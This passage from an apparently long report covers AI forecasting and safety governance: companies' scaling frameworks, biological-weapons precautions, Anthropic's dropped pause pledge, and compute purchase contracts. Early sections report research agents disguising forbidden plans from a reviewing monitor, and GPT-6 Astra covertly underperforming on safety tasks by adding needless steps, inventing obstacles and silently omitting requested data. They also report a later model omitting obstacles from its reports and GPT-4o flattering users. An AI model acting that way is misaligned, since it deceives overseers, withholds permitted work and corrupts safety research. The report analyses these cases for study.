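Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had rerun the same method to try to get a better score by chance, but eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the program that reviewed proposals. None of the methods in the main results came from cheating. The monitor that approved the agents' code and the reviewer that confirmed the cheating both ran on the same model as the agents, so they may have missed the same things.

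The team also tried something closer to the Superalignment plan, in which a weaker AI helps to align a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours developing training data for an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. After training on this data, the early version scored 65% on a simulated test of behaviour, against 72% for the version Anthropic released after its full alignment training. The early version had already received some alignment training, so its score was not due to Sonnet's data alone. More importantly, every task in the study had a score to aim for, so the study did not test the problems that most worried the Superalignment team, which were those where people cannot reliably tell a good answer from a bad one.

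### Astra works less hard on safety

Developers who rely on AI for safety research need some assurance that it is trying to do the work well. In September 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-6 Astra was better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra was flagged for serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. But Transformer reported that Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was "very worried" that Astra was sabotaging safety tasks. OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that if the model tried to underperform covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

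OpenAI published its investigation on 4 November. *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*, an article on the Chinese technology site IT之家, says that OpenAI first noticed the problem on 20 August, two weeks before it began releasing the model. Researchers complained that on safety work Astra added needless preliminary steps, abandoned solutions that worked, and reported obstacles that did not exist. One researcher made no progress for days on a project to test whether models commit sabotage, then progressed rapidly after switching to another model. The company's monitors had not flagged most of these sessions, so the lower number of flags in September gave little reassurance about this kind of behaviour.

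To test the complaint, OpenAI built pairs of programming tasks with the same technical content. It changed only the names in the code, the comments and the documentation, so that one version looked like safety research and the other like research on making models more capable. It graded the work against a hidden list of criteria. Astra met about 10% of them on the safety version and 16% on the capabilities version, while Sol scored almost the same on both.

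OpenAI recalculated the gap after leaving out more and more of the runs:

| Runs left out | Remaining gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| Explicit refusals | 5 |
| Also runs with a stated decision to withhold help | 4.7 |
| Also runs with any ethical doubt in the chain of thought | 0.75 |

The last row suggests that ethical doubts contributed to the poor work, even when Astra neither refused nor wrote that it would hold back. It doesn't prove this, since the doubts may have been more common on tasks that went badly for other reasons.

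The same behaviour appeared in records of employees' everyday use, but rarely. In 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capabilities requests, Astra's chain of thought contained an explicit decision to withhold help without saying so. The true rates may be higher, because the experiment found poor work even when the chain of thought contained no such decision. In one case Astra left a grading model's reasoning out of data a researcher had asked for and chose not to mention the omission.

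OpenAI found no evidence that Astra was trying to hide its abilities or obstruct safety research as part of a plan. OpenAI considered excessive caution the simplest explanation, and telling the model to be careful widened the gap by half. The gap had grown from almost nothing during reinforcement learning, and one automated grader used in training tended to score covert underperformance higher than open refusal or full help. OpenAI could not establish that this grader caused the increase.

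People inside and outside the company disagreed about how much to worry. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI employee known as roon, who said the model seemed "uncomfortable training other models to jailbreak or similar" and that the motive did not look malicious. Neel Nanda, an alignment researcher, replied that an aligned model would have told the user it didn't want to help. Nanda's point matters more to anyone relying on the results. Whatever the motive, if a model quietly does poor work, a researcher may conclude that a safety method fails when it would have worked, or that another model lacks a dangerous ability it has.

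OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was the company's first public release to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the system card also says the model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting on its work.

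## 2023 to early 2026: written rules and their first use

OpenAI's High threshold for AI self-improvement, which GPT-6.2 Astra met, comes from the company's safety framework. Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. Executives who had decided on releases case by case now had to set conditions in advance.

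### From a forecast to a duty

In a safety framework, a developer promises to put specific protections in place if a future model has a particular ability, such as helping someone with basic scientific training to make a biological weapon. Staff test new models for the ability. If they find it, the developer must have the protections in place before release, and in some cases before training the model further.

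Anthropic called its sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after laboratory biosafety levels. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. OpenAI gave forecasts a more direct role. In its first framework, OpenAI (2023) listed forecasting among its tasks and promised to hold back the release of any model that had reached High risk, or that staff predicted would reach it, until safeguards brought the risk down.

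### The three frameworks compared

Anthropic has revised its policy eight times, most recently in July 2026. OpenAI's second version of its own policy dates from April 2025. In May 2026 OpenAI still called that policy the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026), but it began rewriting its safety rules that summer. Google DeepMind issued the third version of its policy in September 2025.

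| | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (April 2025) | Google DeepMind (September 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Described abilities, such as replacing scarce weapons experts or automating AI research | High and Critical levels in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement | "Critical capability levels" in weapons, cybersecurity, manipulation and AI research |
| Warning margin | No fixed size; a report on risks every three to six months | No fixed size | "Alert thresholds" below each level |
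| Who recommends | Internal experts, with comments from other staff | Safety Advisory Group | Safety staff, who draw up a response plan |
| Who decides or can overrule | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; in some cases the board and a trust must also approve | Company leadership; the board can reverse its decisions | Google's internal governance councils |

OpenAI requires safeguards before deployment for models with High capability, and during development as well for models with Critical capability. The company's announcement, quoted in All Global News' *OpenAI May Loosen AI Safeguards Amidst Competition*, defines High capability as the ability to "amplify existing pathways to severe harm" and Critical capability as the ability to open new ones.

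The companies also disagree about which abilities their frameworks should cover. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would no longer test its models for persuasion risk before release, and would instead handle it through its terms of service and by monitoring use. Five months later, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework. A safety researcher who predicts the next model will be dangerously persuasive can therefore trigger a formal response at Google DeepMind, but would have to argue the case outside the framework at OpenAI.

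At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer approves deployments, interprets the policy and proposes changes to it with the chief executive. In October 2024 the company gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, who led the 2020 paper on scaling laws. He knows capability forecasting well, but he also helps run the research that he may have to stop.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), staff comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer together with the risk report. Both documents then go to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders who help choose the board. At least 200 employees see the full report. If NASA had had such a rule in 1986, Boisjoly's objections would have reached Aldrich along with Thiokol's recommendation to launch. But the board and the trust usually learn of the decision only after the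 two executives have made it. They must approve it only when Anthropic's case relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models already create the risk.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group gained power in spring 2025, when the company moved all its safety governance to the group. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* reports that the chair was Sandhini Agarwal, who had been at the company for five years, and that chairs serve one-year terms. OpenAI did not name the other members in its framework. The preparedness team lost two heads in under a year. OpenAI reassigned Aleksander Mądry to work on reasoning in July 2024, and his successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, stepped down the next spring to become an intern on a healthcare team. That much turnover makes it hard for anyone to build up a record of good or bad predictions. A former employee told Obsolete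 that they "could never really tell what we had promised, if we had done it".

The 2025 revision also gave OpenAI's leaders more freedom to release risky models. Previously, they could not release a model that posed more than a medium risk after safeguards. According to Fortune, they may now release a High-risk model with suitable safeguards, and would consider releasing even a Critical-risk one if a rival had already released something similar. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, found the new structure more sensible than the old, but objected that OpenAI rarely states how sure it must be that a safeguard works. Where it doesn't, staff who disagree about a safeguard have no standard for settling the disagreement.

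### How far ability can move between tests

Staff can't test a model continuously, so its abilities may grow between tests. Under their first frameworks, developers timed their tests by effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better methods. If a new method is twice as efficient, each unit of compute counts double. OpenAI promised to test at every twofold increase and Anthropic at every fourfold increase, while Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase.

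Suppose a dangerous task has ten steps, a model must get all of them right, and in testing it fails each step 20% of the time. Suppose also that every fourfold increase in effective compute halves that failure rate.

| Rise since the last test | Chance of failing a step | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 11% |
| 2 times | 14% | 22% |
| 4 times | 10% | 35% |
| 6 times | 8% | 43% |

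With fourfold intervals between tests, a model's success rate could rise from one in nine to one in three before the next test. Under Kaplan's original formula, loss would fall by only 7% over the same interval, so staff watching the loss curve would see little reason to test early.

Anthropic's first answer was a buffer. Its tests were meant to raise an alarm once a model's effective compute came within a factor of six of the level at which the danger begins. Staff were to test at every fourfold increase in effective compute, so at least one test would always fall inside the buffer. In the worst case, they would test a model just below one-sixth of the dangerous level and find nothing. The next test would come at about two-thirds of that level, when a further 1.5-fold increase would reach it.

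The current policy gives an example in which effective compute grows ninefold a year. At that rate, a fourfold rise would take about seven and a half months, and a 1.5-fold rise about two months. If progress doubled in speed, which the policy treats as 81-fold growth a year (nine times nine), the 1.5-fold rise would give the company about five weeks between the alarm and the danger. Safeguards that take longer than that to build would have to be ready beforehand.

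The buffer works only if staff can recognise a model that is a sixfold rise away from the threshold. In a review of the policy's first year, Anthropic admitted that its methods could not confidently predict this, and that its tests in one area had not been designed to establish the buffer. It had relied on "empirical observations and rough predictions". Some tests had also left out basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or try several times, which would make a model look further from the threshold than it was.

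In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the sixfold buffer with a general requirement to make informal estimates of future progress. It kept the fourfold interval but extended the time limit for testing improvements made after pretraining from three months to six. It had missed the old limit by three days while staff improved the elicitation, and it argued that rushing made the tests worse. That is reasonable, but a longer interval also allows more progress to go undetected.

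Under its 2026 policy, Anthropic must publish a separate risk analysis when it releases a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than those it has already analysed. It must do the same within 30 days of deciding that an internal model could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research. There is no interval based on compute, so staff who disagree about how capable a model is may also disagree about whether the policy requires an analysis.

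### DeepMind commissions a forecast

Google DeepMind had meanwhile asked outsiders to predict when its models would pass such tests. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong, Aitchison and colleagues tested the company's Gemini 1.0 models in four areas: persuasion and deception, cybersecurity, self-proliferation (a model's ability to acquire resources and copy itself to other computers) and self-reasoning (its ability to reason about and modify itself). They split the harder tasks into milestones to see partial progress in models that failed. They found early warning signs but no strong dangerous capabilities.

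They also commissioned professional forecasters from the Swift Centre to estimate when a model would first score highly on the tests. The estimates varied by test, from roughly 2025 to 2029. Unlike most people who make such forecasts inside a company, the forecasters had no launch to defend or budget to win.

The forecast has held up best in cybersecurity. In 2025 Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro had reached the alert threshold for one of its cybersecurity levels, and in September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra met that company's far more demanding Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Forecasts that placed strong hacking ability only at the end of the decade were too cautious. Progress in self-reasoning looked slower. In 2025 DeepMind researchers tested several leading models on harder tests of stealth and situational awareness, and found no concerning level of either.

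A stricter check would need current models' scores on the original tests, and DeepMind does not appear to have published those scores. An event with a median forecast date of 2029 also isn't late yet, and a single missed median would show little, because the forecaster gave an even chance that the event would come later. The forecasts had no formal consequence. Two months after the study, Google DeepMind published its framework, which requires a response once a model reaches an alert threshold, regardless of any predicted date.

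### Three decisions about biological weapons

The first framework decisions that outsiders can follow in any detail came in 2025. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site relaying an investigation by TIME, reports that in February five members of Anthropic's frontier red team, which probes models for dangerous abilities, received the results of a controlled trial. These suggested that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was about to launch, could help terrorists make biological weapons. The team studied the data for hours but could not tell whether the model was safe, and Anthropic delayed the release by ten days.

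The story comes largely from Logan Graham, who leads the team, and it reflects well on his employer. If it is accurate, waiting was an easy choice, because a ten-day delay was minor for Anthropic compared with the harm at stake and gave staff time to improve their evidence. Anthropic then released the model with its ordinary ASL-2 protections. The company forecast in the system card a substantial probability that its next model would need ASL-3, which requires tighter security against theft and filters that block help with weapons.

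The forecast came true three months later. In a trial for Claude Opus 4, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon, some with the model and some with only the internet. Expert graders gave the plans made with the model an average of 63%, about two and a half times the 25% average for the others. The trial tested only written plans, and Anthropic said it had not determined that the model had passed the threshold. But Anthropic had clearly ruled this out for every earlier model and could no longer do so, so it launched Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 on 22 May 2025. It released the less capable Claude Sonnet 4 under ASL-2.

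This was the first precautionary designation under Anthropic's policy. The company added the protection when staff could not say whether the model was dangerous, which placed the burden of proof on the opposite side from where Thiokol's managers had placed it.

The precaution had also become fairly easy to take by then. Anthropic had published its plans for ASL-3 the previous October. They included filters that checked requests and answers in real time, slower monitoring that could pass suspicious conversations to a stronger model, and procedures for blocking new ways round the filters. In research Anthropic published in January 2025, an early version of the filters added about 24% to the compute needed to run a model. If Anthropic had started this work only when the trial results came in, it would have had to choose between a long delay and an unprotected launch, and staff who doubted the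 danger would have had a much stronger reason to object to the precaution. Anthropic counts the pressure to prepare as one of its policy's successes.

Eight days before the launch, however, Anthropic had made ASL-3 easier to meet. The earlier version required no protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) extended this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and to anyone inside the company whom a state had compromised. Anthropic argued that the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting past the filters, and that the few employees able to steal a model hardly changed the risk. The argument is reasonable, but the timing shows that a written standard does little to bind a company that can rewrite it just before it first applies.

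OpenAI made a similar decision in July. In February, it had forecast in the system card for its deep research tool that its models were on the cusp of helping novices create known biological threats. On 17 July it launched ChatGPT agent, which browses the web and carries out tasks on its own virtual computer, and treated it as High in biology and chemistry. OpenAI said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm, and was acting as a precaution. It applied the same reasoning to Critical, the top level of its scale, in August 2026, when *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) stated that the company could not rule out Critical cybersecurity abilities in GPT-6 Astra.

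In these cases the sceptics and the worriers at each company did not need to agree, because both companies could launch with the safeguards in place. The drawback is that nobody found out who was right. In 2026, Anthropic acknowledged that its policy had not produced a consensus about how much risk particular models carried. thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, added that the risk remained especially unclear in biology.

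### The update that testers disliked

An OpenAI decision in April 2025 shows what could happen to a warning about something the frameworks did not cover. The company was preparing an update to GPT-4o, the main model behind ChatGPT, and had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI later said that the new reward and other changes had weakened the existing reward that had been limiting flattery.

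The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and users who received it in a trial seemed to like it. But some of the expert testers who tried it before launch said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree, so the testers had no score to support their concern. OpenAI launched the update. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, the company's May 2025 post, describes the choice as whether to withhold an update with good results because of subjective impressions alone.

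OpenAI finished rolling out the update on 25 April. The model praised users' bad ideas, validated their doubts and fuelled their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. The company called the launch "the wrong call" and promised to block future releases over such concerns even when the measurements looked good.

The testers were in much the same position as Boisjoly, who had seen the soot on the seals but could not quantify his concern. They were also judging whether people liked the answers, which the trial appeared to measure. If users' ratings rewarded flattery, favourable ratings would be no evidence against the testers' concern. A safety team with the same doubt about biological weapons that year could say that it had not ruled out the model reaching a set threshold. OpenAI had no threshold for sycophancy, and the testers' uncertainty counted in favour of launching.

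OpenAI explained the testers' objections because the launch went badly. Outsiders would not know if testers had also felt uneasy about ten updates that turned out fine. A company that halted every release over a vague impression would stop many good ones. The promise to take such impressions seriously is hard to assess without a record of how often they prove right.

### Anthropic drops its pledge to pause

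On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced its policy with a third version. In the previous version, Anthropic had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, regardless of what other companies did. The Indian Express reported in *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up* that, under the new version, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a competitor had already released a comparable or better one.

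Anthropic describes the reason as a collective action problem. If it paused to add safeguards while others continued without them, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic could also no longer do safety research on leading models. It concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen", but thinks it is likely enough to prepare for.

The argument depends on a forecast of how rivals would behave if Anthropic paused. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that other companies create a 10% risk of catastrophe while Anthropic is also developing models, and that Anthropic's models add one percentage point, for a total of 11%. A pause would remove Anthropic's contribution, but the others might become more careless without its research and example. The pause would reduce the total risk if theirs rose to 10.5%, but increase it if theirs rose to 12%. People who agree about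 how capable the next model will be can still disagree about which of these would happen, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in believing the higher number.

Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. The first is when it has, or is about to have, a model that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead. The second is when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument. It will then delay until it matches their level of protection. It does not promise to delay when a competitor is close behind with weak safeguards, which is the situation it says it expects.

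For everything else, Anthropic now separates what it plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. It also sets public goals, which it grades itself on but does not treat as hard commitments. One goal was to find ways round its own biological weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders it pays to do so through its bug bounty. Anthropic set this goal in February 2026 with "moderate confidence" and a deadline of January 2027. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met the goal on 6 October. Unlike most of the older commitments, this was a dated forecast with a clear outcome, though Anthropic chose the target and judged the result itself.

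Holden Karnofsky, who had promoted such policies before he joined Anthropic, argued for the rewrite. By thezvi's account, he thinks that making specific commitments was a mistake and that aspirational goals work better. The policy's early history gives this view some support. Anthropic had committed to a sixfold buffer that nobody knew how to measure and to a timetable that encouraged hurried tests. It now says that fixed lists of safeguards for future models proved "overly rigid", because nobody can specify the right ones so far ahead. Karnofsky has a personal interest, since he is married to Anthropic's president, but he had also put time and reputation into the approach he was abandoning.

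Critics could accept all this and still object to dropping the pledge, because a company can replace a bad test and still promise to stop when it has no adequate safeguards. They also pointed out that if Anthropic had only ever meant to pause when others did, it could have said so in 2023. OpenAI's 2025 clause about rivals' releases shows that such wording was possible. thezvi argued that people had relied on the promise when making important decisions, and that breaking it made later agreements between companies, or with governments, harder to trust. He gave Anthropic credit for announcing the change before it had broken the old rule in practice. He called the new text "a plan of action, not a set of commitments", though he sees some value in the new risk reports and in the approvals that Anthropic needs before big advances in capability.

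The timing supports the critics somewhat. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had written that it was becoming harder to rule out its threshold for automated AI research, and that doing so required more subjective judgement than it liked. The old pledge would have cost little while rule-outs were easy. Anthropic withdrew it as the chance of having to honour it was rising. This also fits the company's own explanation, because a firm that foresees a bad rule would want to change it before the rule applies. (The rewrite came out on the day the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic until the end of the week to relax its limits on military use, but those limits belong to a separate policy.)

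The new version also changed what happens when staff cannot agree. Under the old policy, if they could not rule out a threshold and had no adequate safeguards, the company had to stop. Now they write a risk report, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the benefits justify the risk. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, bases its case on a chain of claims, such as that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It lists limitations, including the chance that relevant abilities will change suddenly with scale. Readers can see which claim they doubt, which improves on a bare finding that a model is below a threshold, but doubt no longer triggers anything automatically.

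Anthropic gave forecasts more weight than before in one respect. Its threshold for automated AI research is met if its models could replace all its researchers and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if staff "observe or expect" AI progress at double the normal rate, plausibly because of automation. The company changed the definition in April and again in July, when it excluded a case that staff had been debating, in which AI tools greatly speed up research but other obstacles keep overall progress steady.

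On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told US regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models", not on its current ones (Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic had said it did not think that model met the threshold, but was uncertain. The two statements can both be true because the system card was about a single model and the notice to regulators was about the direction of the company's research. Three weeks after notifying regulators, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), nine months after giving up its promise to do so.

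## 2024 to 2026: buying computing power years ahead

Anthropic can pause a release at short notice, but it can't cancel most of its orders for computing power. Developers order computing power long before they know how capable their models will be or how many people will pay to use them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, says it takes a year or two to build or reserve a data centre. A developer that waits for customers has to rent whatever capacity is left, usually at a higher price.

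### What the contracts require

The best evidence on these orders comes from the prospectus that a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public, since the law penalises false statements in it. Anthropic filed its prospectus, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), on 26 October. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) gives the terms of the main deals:

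| Supplier | Amount | Term | When Anthropic can leave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom (leases of Google-designed chips) | About $161 billion | Five-year leases | Only on a default |
| Google | At least $114.5 billion | To July 2033 | Only if Google commits a serious breach and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110 billion | To April 2036 | Only if Amazon does the same |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | To May 2033 | Only for a breach or undelivered capacity |
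| SpaceXAI | Up to $120.5 billion | Into 2029 | On 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |

Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon a minimum amount even if it doesn't use the computers. Its minimum purchase commitments, which exclude equipment leases like Broadcom's, grew from about $55 billion at the end of 2025 to $265.6 billion six months later. With leases included, the total reached $900.9 billion by 10 November 2026, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). About $70.7 billion of that is due in the year to September 2027, and some payments run to 2045. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* (2026) reports another $150 billion to $175 billion in possible payments under deals with no fixed dollar commitment.

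Some reports give lower totals, including Reuters's September figure of $518 billion, which was based on an earlier confidential draft. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026) warns against treating the totals as interchangeable. Reuters also reported that Anthropic either could not cancel about 80% of that spending or would owe it even if it did not use the computing power.

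In June 2026, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue still to come, about 4% of the minimum purchases it had committed to make. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about 80% of its revenue in the first half of the year came from businesses that pay by use, many of which can cut back or leave with little or no notice.

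### When growth misses the forecast

Suppose a developer needs one unit of compute today and must order two years ahead. If it expects demand to grow tenfold a year, it orders 100 units, but it will need only nine if demand grows threefold a year.

| Growth the developer ordered for | Actual growth | Capacity | Demand | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tenfold | Threefold | 100 | 9 | 91% of capacity unused |
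| Threefold | Tenfold | 9 | 100 | 91% of demand unmet |

The long lead time makes this much worse. With a lead time of only one year, the developer would have ordered ten units and needed three, leaving 70% unused.

If each unit costs 1 and earns 2 when customers use it, the developer that ordered too much pays 100 and earns 18, so it loses 82. With a perfect forecast, it would have made a profit of 9, so the mistake cost it 91. The developer that ordered too little pays 9 and earns 18, making a profit of 9. With a perfect forecast, it would have made 100, so its mistake also cost 91, but it can still pay its bills.

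Researchers can use the spare computers to train better models. Those models may bring in revenue later, but too late to pay this year's suppliers.

### Why Amodei bought less than his forecast suggested

In a February 2026 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei why Anthropic wasn't buying more computing power. Amodei had predicted a "country of geniuses in a data center", his term for AI that matches Nobel laureates in intellect and can do any digital work. He gave it roughly even odds of arriving within one to three years and at least a 95% chance within ten. Patel thought anyone who believed this should want the biggest data centre they could get.

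Amodei answered by projecting Anthropic's revenue, which The Decoder (2026) reports was about $100 million in 2023, $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. If it kept growing tenfold a year, it would reach an annual rate of $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Anthropic could order $1 trillion a year of compute to match. But if revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion by then, and Amodei said that after such an order even revenue of $800 billion would leave the company bankrupt.

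He was fairly sure when the technology would arrive, to within a year or two, but much less sure when customers would pay for it. He thought trillions of dollars in revenue might follow one or two years after the technology, or conceivably five. Even a cure has to be manufactured and approved, he said, and Covid vaccines took a year and a half to reach everyone. The order could therefore ruin the company even if his capability forecast was right.

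Patel replied that real geniuses wouldn't have to wait for cautious customers, because they could start their own companies or do AI research for Anthropic. Amodei doubted that $1 trillion a year of compute would achieve much more than $300 billion, because returns diminish at that scale. Kaplan's original scaling law gives his view some support, since 3.3 times the compute lowers loss by only about 6%, but it doesn't predict what abilities that reduction would bring. When Patel said the extra compute would matter if a competitor bought it, Amodei replied that the competitor might go bankrupt first.

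Amodei also argued that the industry was building about as much as his forecast implied. He roughly estimated that it was adding 10 to 15 gigawatts of capacity in 2026 and tripling that each year, which would make about 300 gigawatts in 2029. At $10 billion to $15 billion per gigawatt a year, that would cost $3 trillion to $4.5 trillion a year. He would not give Anthropic's share.

To maximise expected profit, Anthropic probably should have ordered more computing power. Serving customers cost it about 15 cents per dollar of revenue in the first half of 2026, before marketing and partner fees. By the same reasoning as the rule for precautions, extra capacity for customers is worth buying if there is more than a 15% chance that it will be needed at current prices. But if the extra orders bankrupted the company in 2027, it would not benefit from a correct forecast for 2028.

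Amodei said that some rivals "have not written down the spreadsheet" and were spending without understanding the risk. He offered no evidence, and the comparison makes Anthropic look good. It's hard to tell how much of Anthropic's restraint was prudence, because it could not have borrowed $1 trillion a year even if it had wanted to.

In his account, profit is an odd measure of success because an unusually profitable year may mean that the company ordered too little compute. In his simplified example, a developer pays $100 billion for compute, uses half to serve customers and earns $150 billion, for a profit of $50 billion. If demand is higher than expected, profit rises because customers take compute that researchers would have used. Lower demand leaves more compute for research, but the company may lose money.

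### Eighty times instead of ten

Anthropic ordered too little computing power for early 2026. Amodei said in May that revenue and usage had grown at an annualised rate of about 80 times in the first quarter, while the company had planned for ten. That is about threefold growth over the quarter, compared with a planned 1.8-fold. A company that began the quarter with exactly enough capacity and followed the tenfold plan would have ended it with 59% of what it needed. The real gap may have been larger, because Amodei had said in February that Anthropic's purchases wouldn't cover a tenfold increase.

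The growth figures are his own, but Anthropic's prospectus supports the general picture. The company wrote that demand had consistently exceeded its available compute. Its revenue per dollar spent on compute rose from $0.40 in early 2025 to $2.08 in the second quarter of 2026, as more customers competed for capacity it had bought 12 to 18 months earlier.

Anthropic filled part of the gap with a more flexible contract. InterCapital (2026) describes a deal, made public in May, to rent computers from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month. Either side could end it on 90 days' notice. By October Anthropic had agreed to pay about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI delivered all the capacity, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026). The exit clause limits Anthropic's losses if demand falls, but it lets the supplier end the contract while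 demand is high.

The surge didn't last. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, which is equivalent to growing about 4.4-fold in a year. He attributes the slowdown to strong competition and customers' dislike of several Claude models, which a forecast of Anthropic's own capabilities would not have captured. Revenue was still ahead of the original trend. Tenfold annual growth from $10 billion at the start of the year would have brought it to about $42 billion a year by mid-August, when Anthropic was earning at a rate of $67 billion a year.

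Amodei had said he would rather risk being unable to meet demand than risk bankruptcy, so the shortage doesn't show that he was wrong to hold back. A buyer who had treated the first quarter's growth as the new trend would have ordered enough computing power for annual revenue of about $800 billion by December.

Anthropic nevertheless committed far more money after the surge. Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest deals will cost an average of $103 billion a year once the suppliers deliver, about one and a half times its annualised third-quarter revenue. Mowshowitz says the company has $131 billion in hand, so it could probably pay the next year's bills even if growth stopped, but paying for later years depends on continued growth.

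These bills also make safety precautions more expensive. Anthropic's bill for the year to September 2027 is $70.7 billion, an average of $5.9 billion a month, and it owes most of that even if it holds a model back. A pause would cost less than the whole bill because older models would still bring in revenue. Even so, ordering computing power on the basis of an optimistic forecast raises the break-even probability in any later argument about whether to delay a release.

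### OpenAI's plans and its finance chief

OpenAI confidentially submitted a draft prospectus in June 2026 (Wheatley, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files its IPO paperwork*), so outsiders know its plans mainly from leaks and presentations to investors. In February 2026 it told investors it would spend about $600 billion on compute, and by July the figure had risen 43% to $856 billion (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Over the same period its projected cash burn fell to $278 billion, so OpenAI must also have raised its revenue forecast or expected to save money elsewhere. The $856 billion is planned spending, so it isn't comparable with Anthropic's $900.9 billion in contracts and leases.

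The Information reported, according to Notebookcheck, that OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, questioned whether the company needed to spend so heavily on servers and whether its slowing revenue growth could support $600 billion of spending over five years. She had also reportedly told colleagues that OpenAI wouldn't be ready to sell shares in 2026. Reuters could not verify the report. The Wall Street Journal separately reported that she wanted more discipline over data-centre spending and that this had caused disagreement with Sam Altman, the chief executive. Friar and Altman called the Journal's report "ridiculous" in a joint statement (Fortune, 2026).

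Some disagreement is fairly likely, since two news organisations with their own sources reported it. The claim that Altman shut Friar out has less support. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rift* repeats The Information's claim that he left her out of some financial discussions, including a meeting with a major investor about buying servers. Zitron, a persistent critic of OpenAI, adds in *OpenAI CFO Doesn't Believe Company Ready For IPO* that she had not reported to Altman since August 2025. If both claims are true, the person responsible for forecasting revenue had little direct influence on orders that depended on that revenue.

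OpenAI's 2025 results favoured buying more computing power. Its revenue was $13 billion, above its own target, and it spent $34 billion, according to Financial Times figures cited in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (Stan, 2026). Zitron quotes The Information as reporting that OpenAI's margins suffered that year because it had to buy expensive compute at the last minute. Altman could cite those late purchases as a reason to order early, but OpenAI had reportedly missed a revenue target by April 2026, which Friar could cite as a reason not to.

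OpenAI's compute plans moved in Altman's direction, since the July figure was well above the one Friar had reportedly questioned. Altman later said that the share sale would not happen in 2026, which was Friar's reported view, though he may have had other reasons. The reported dispute was about revenue, which they could have disagreed about even with the same capability forecast. Nothing in these reports suggests that they disagreed about what OpenAI's models would be able to do.

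### Google sells chips to a rival

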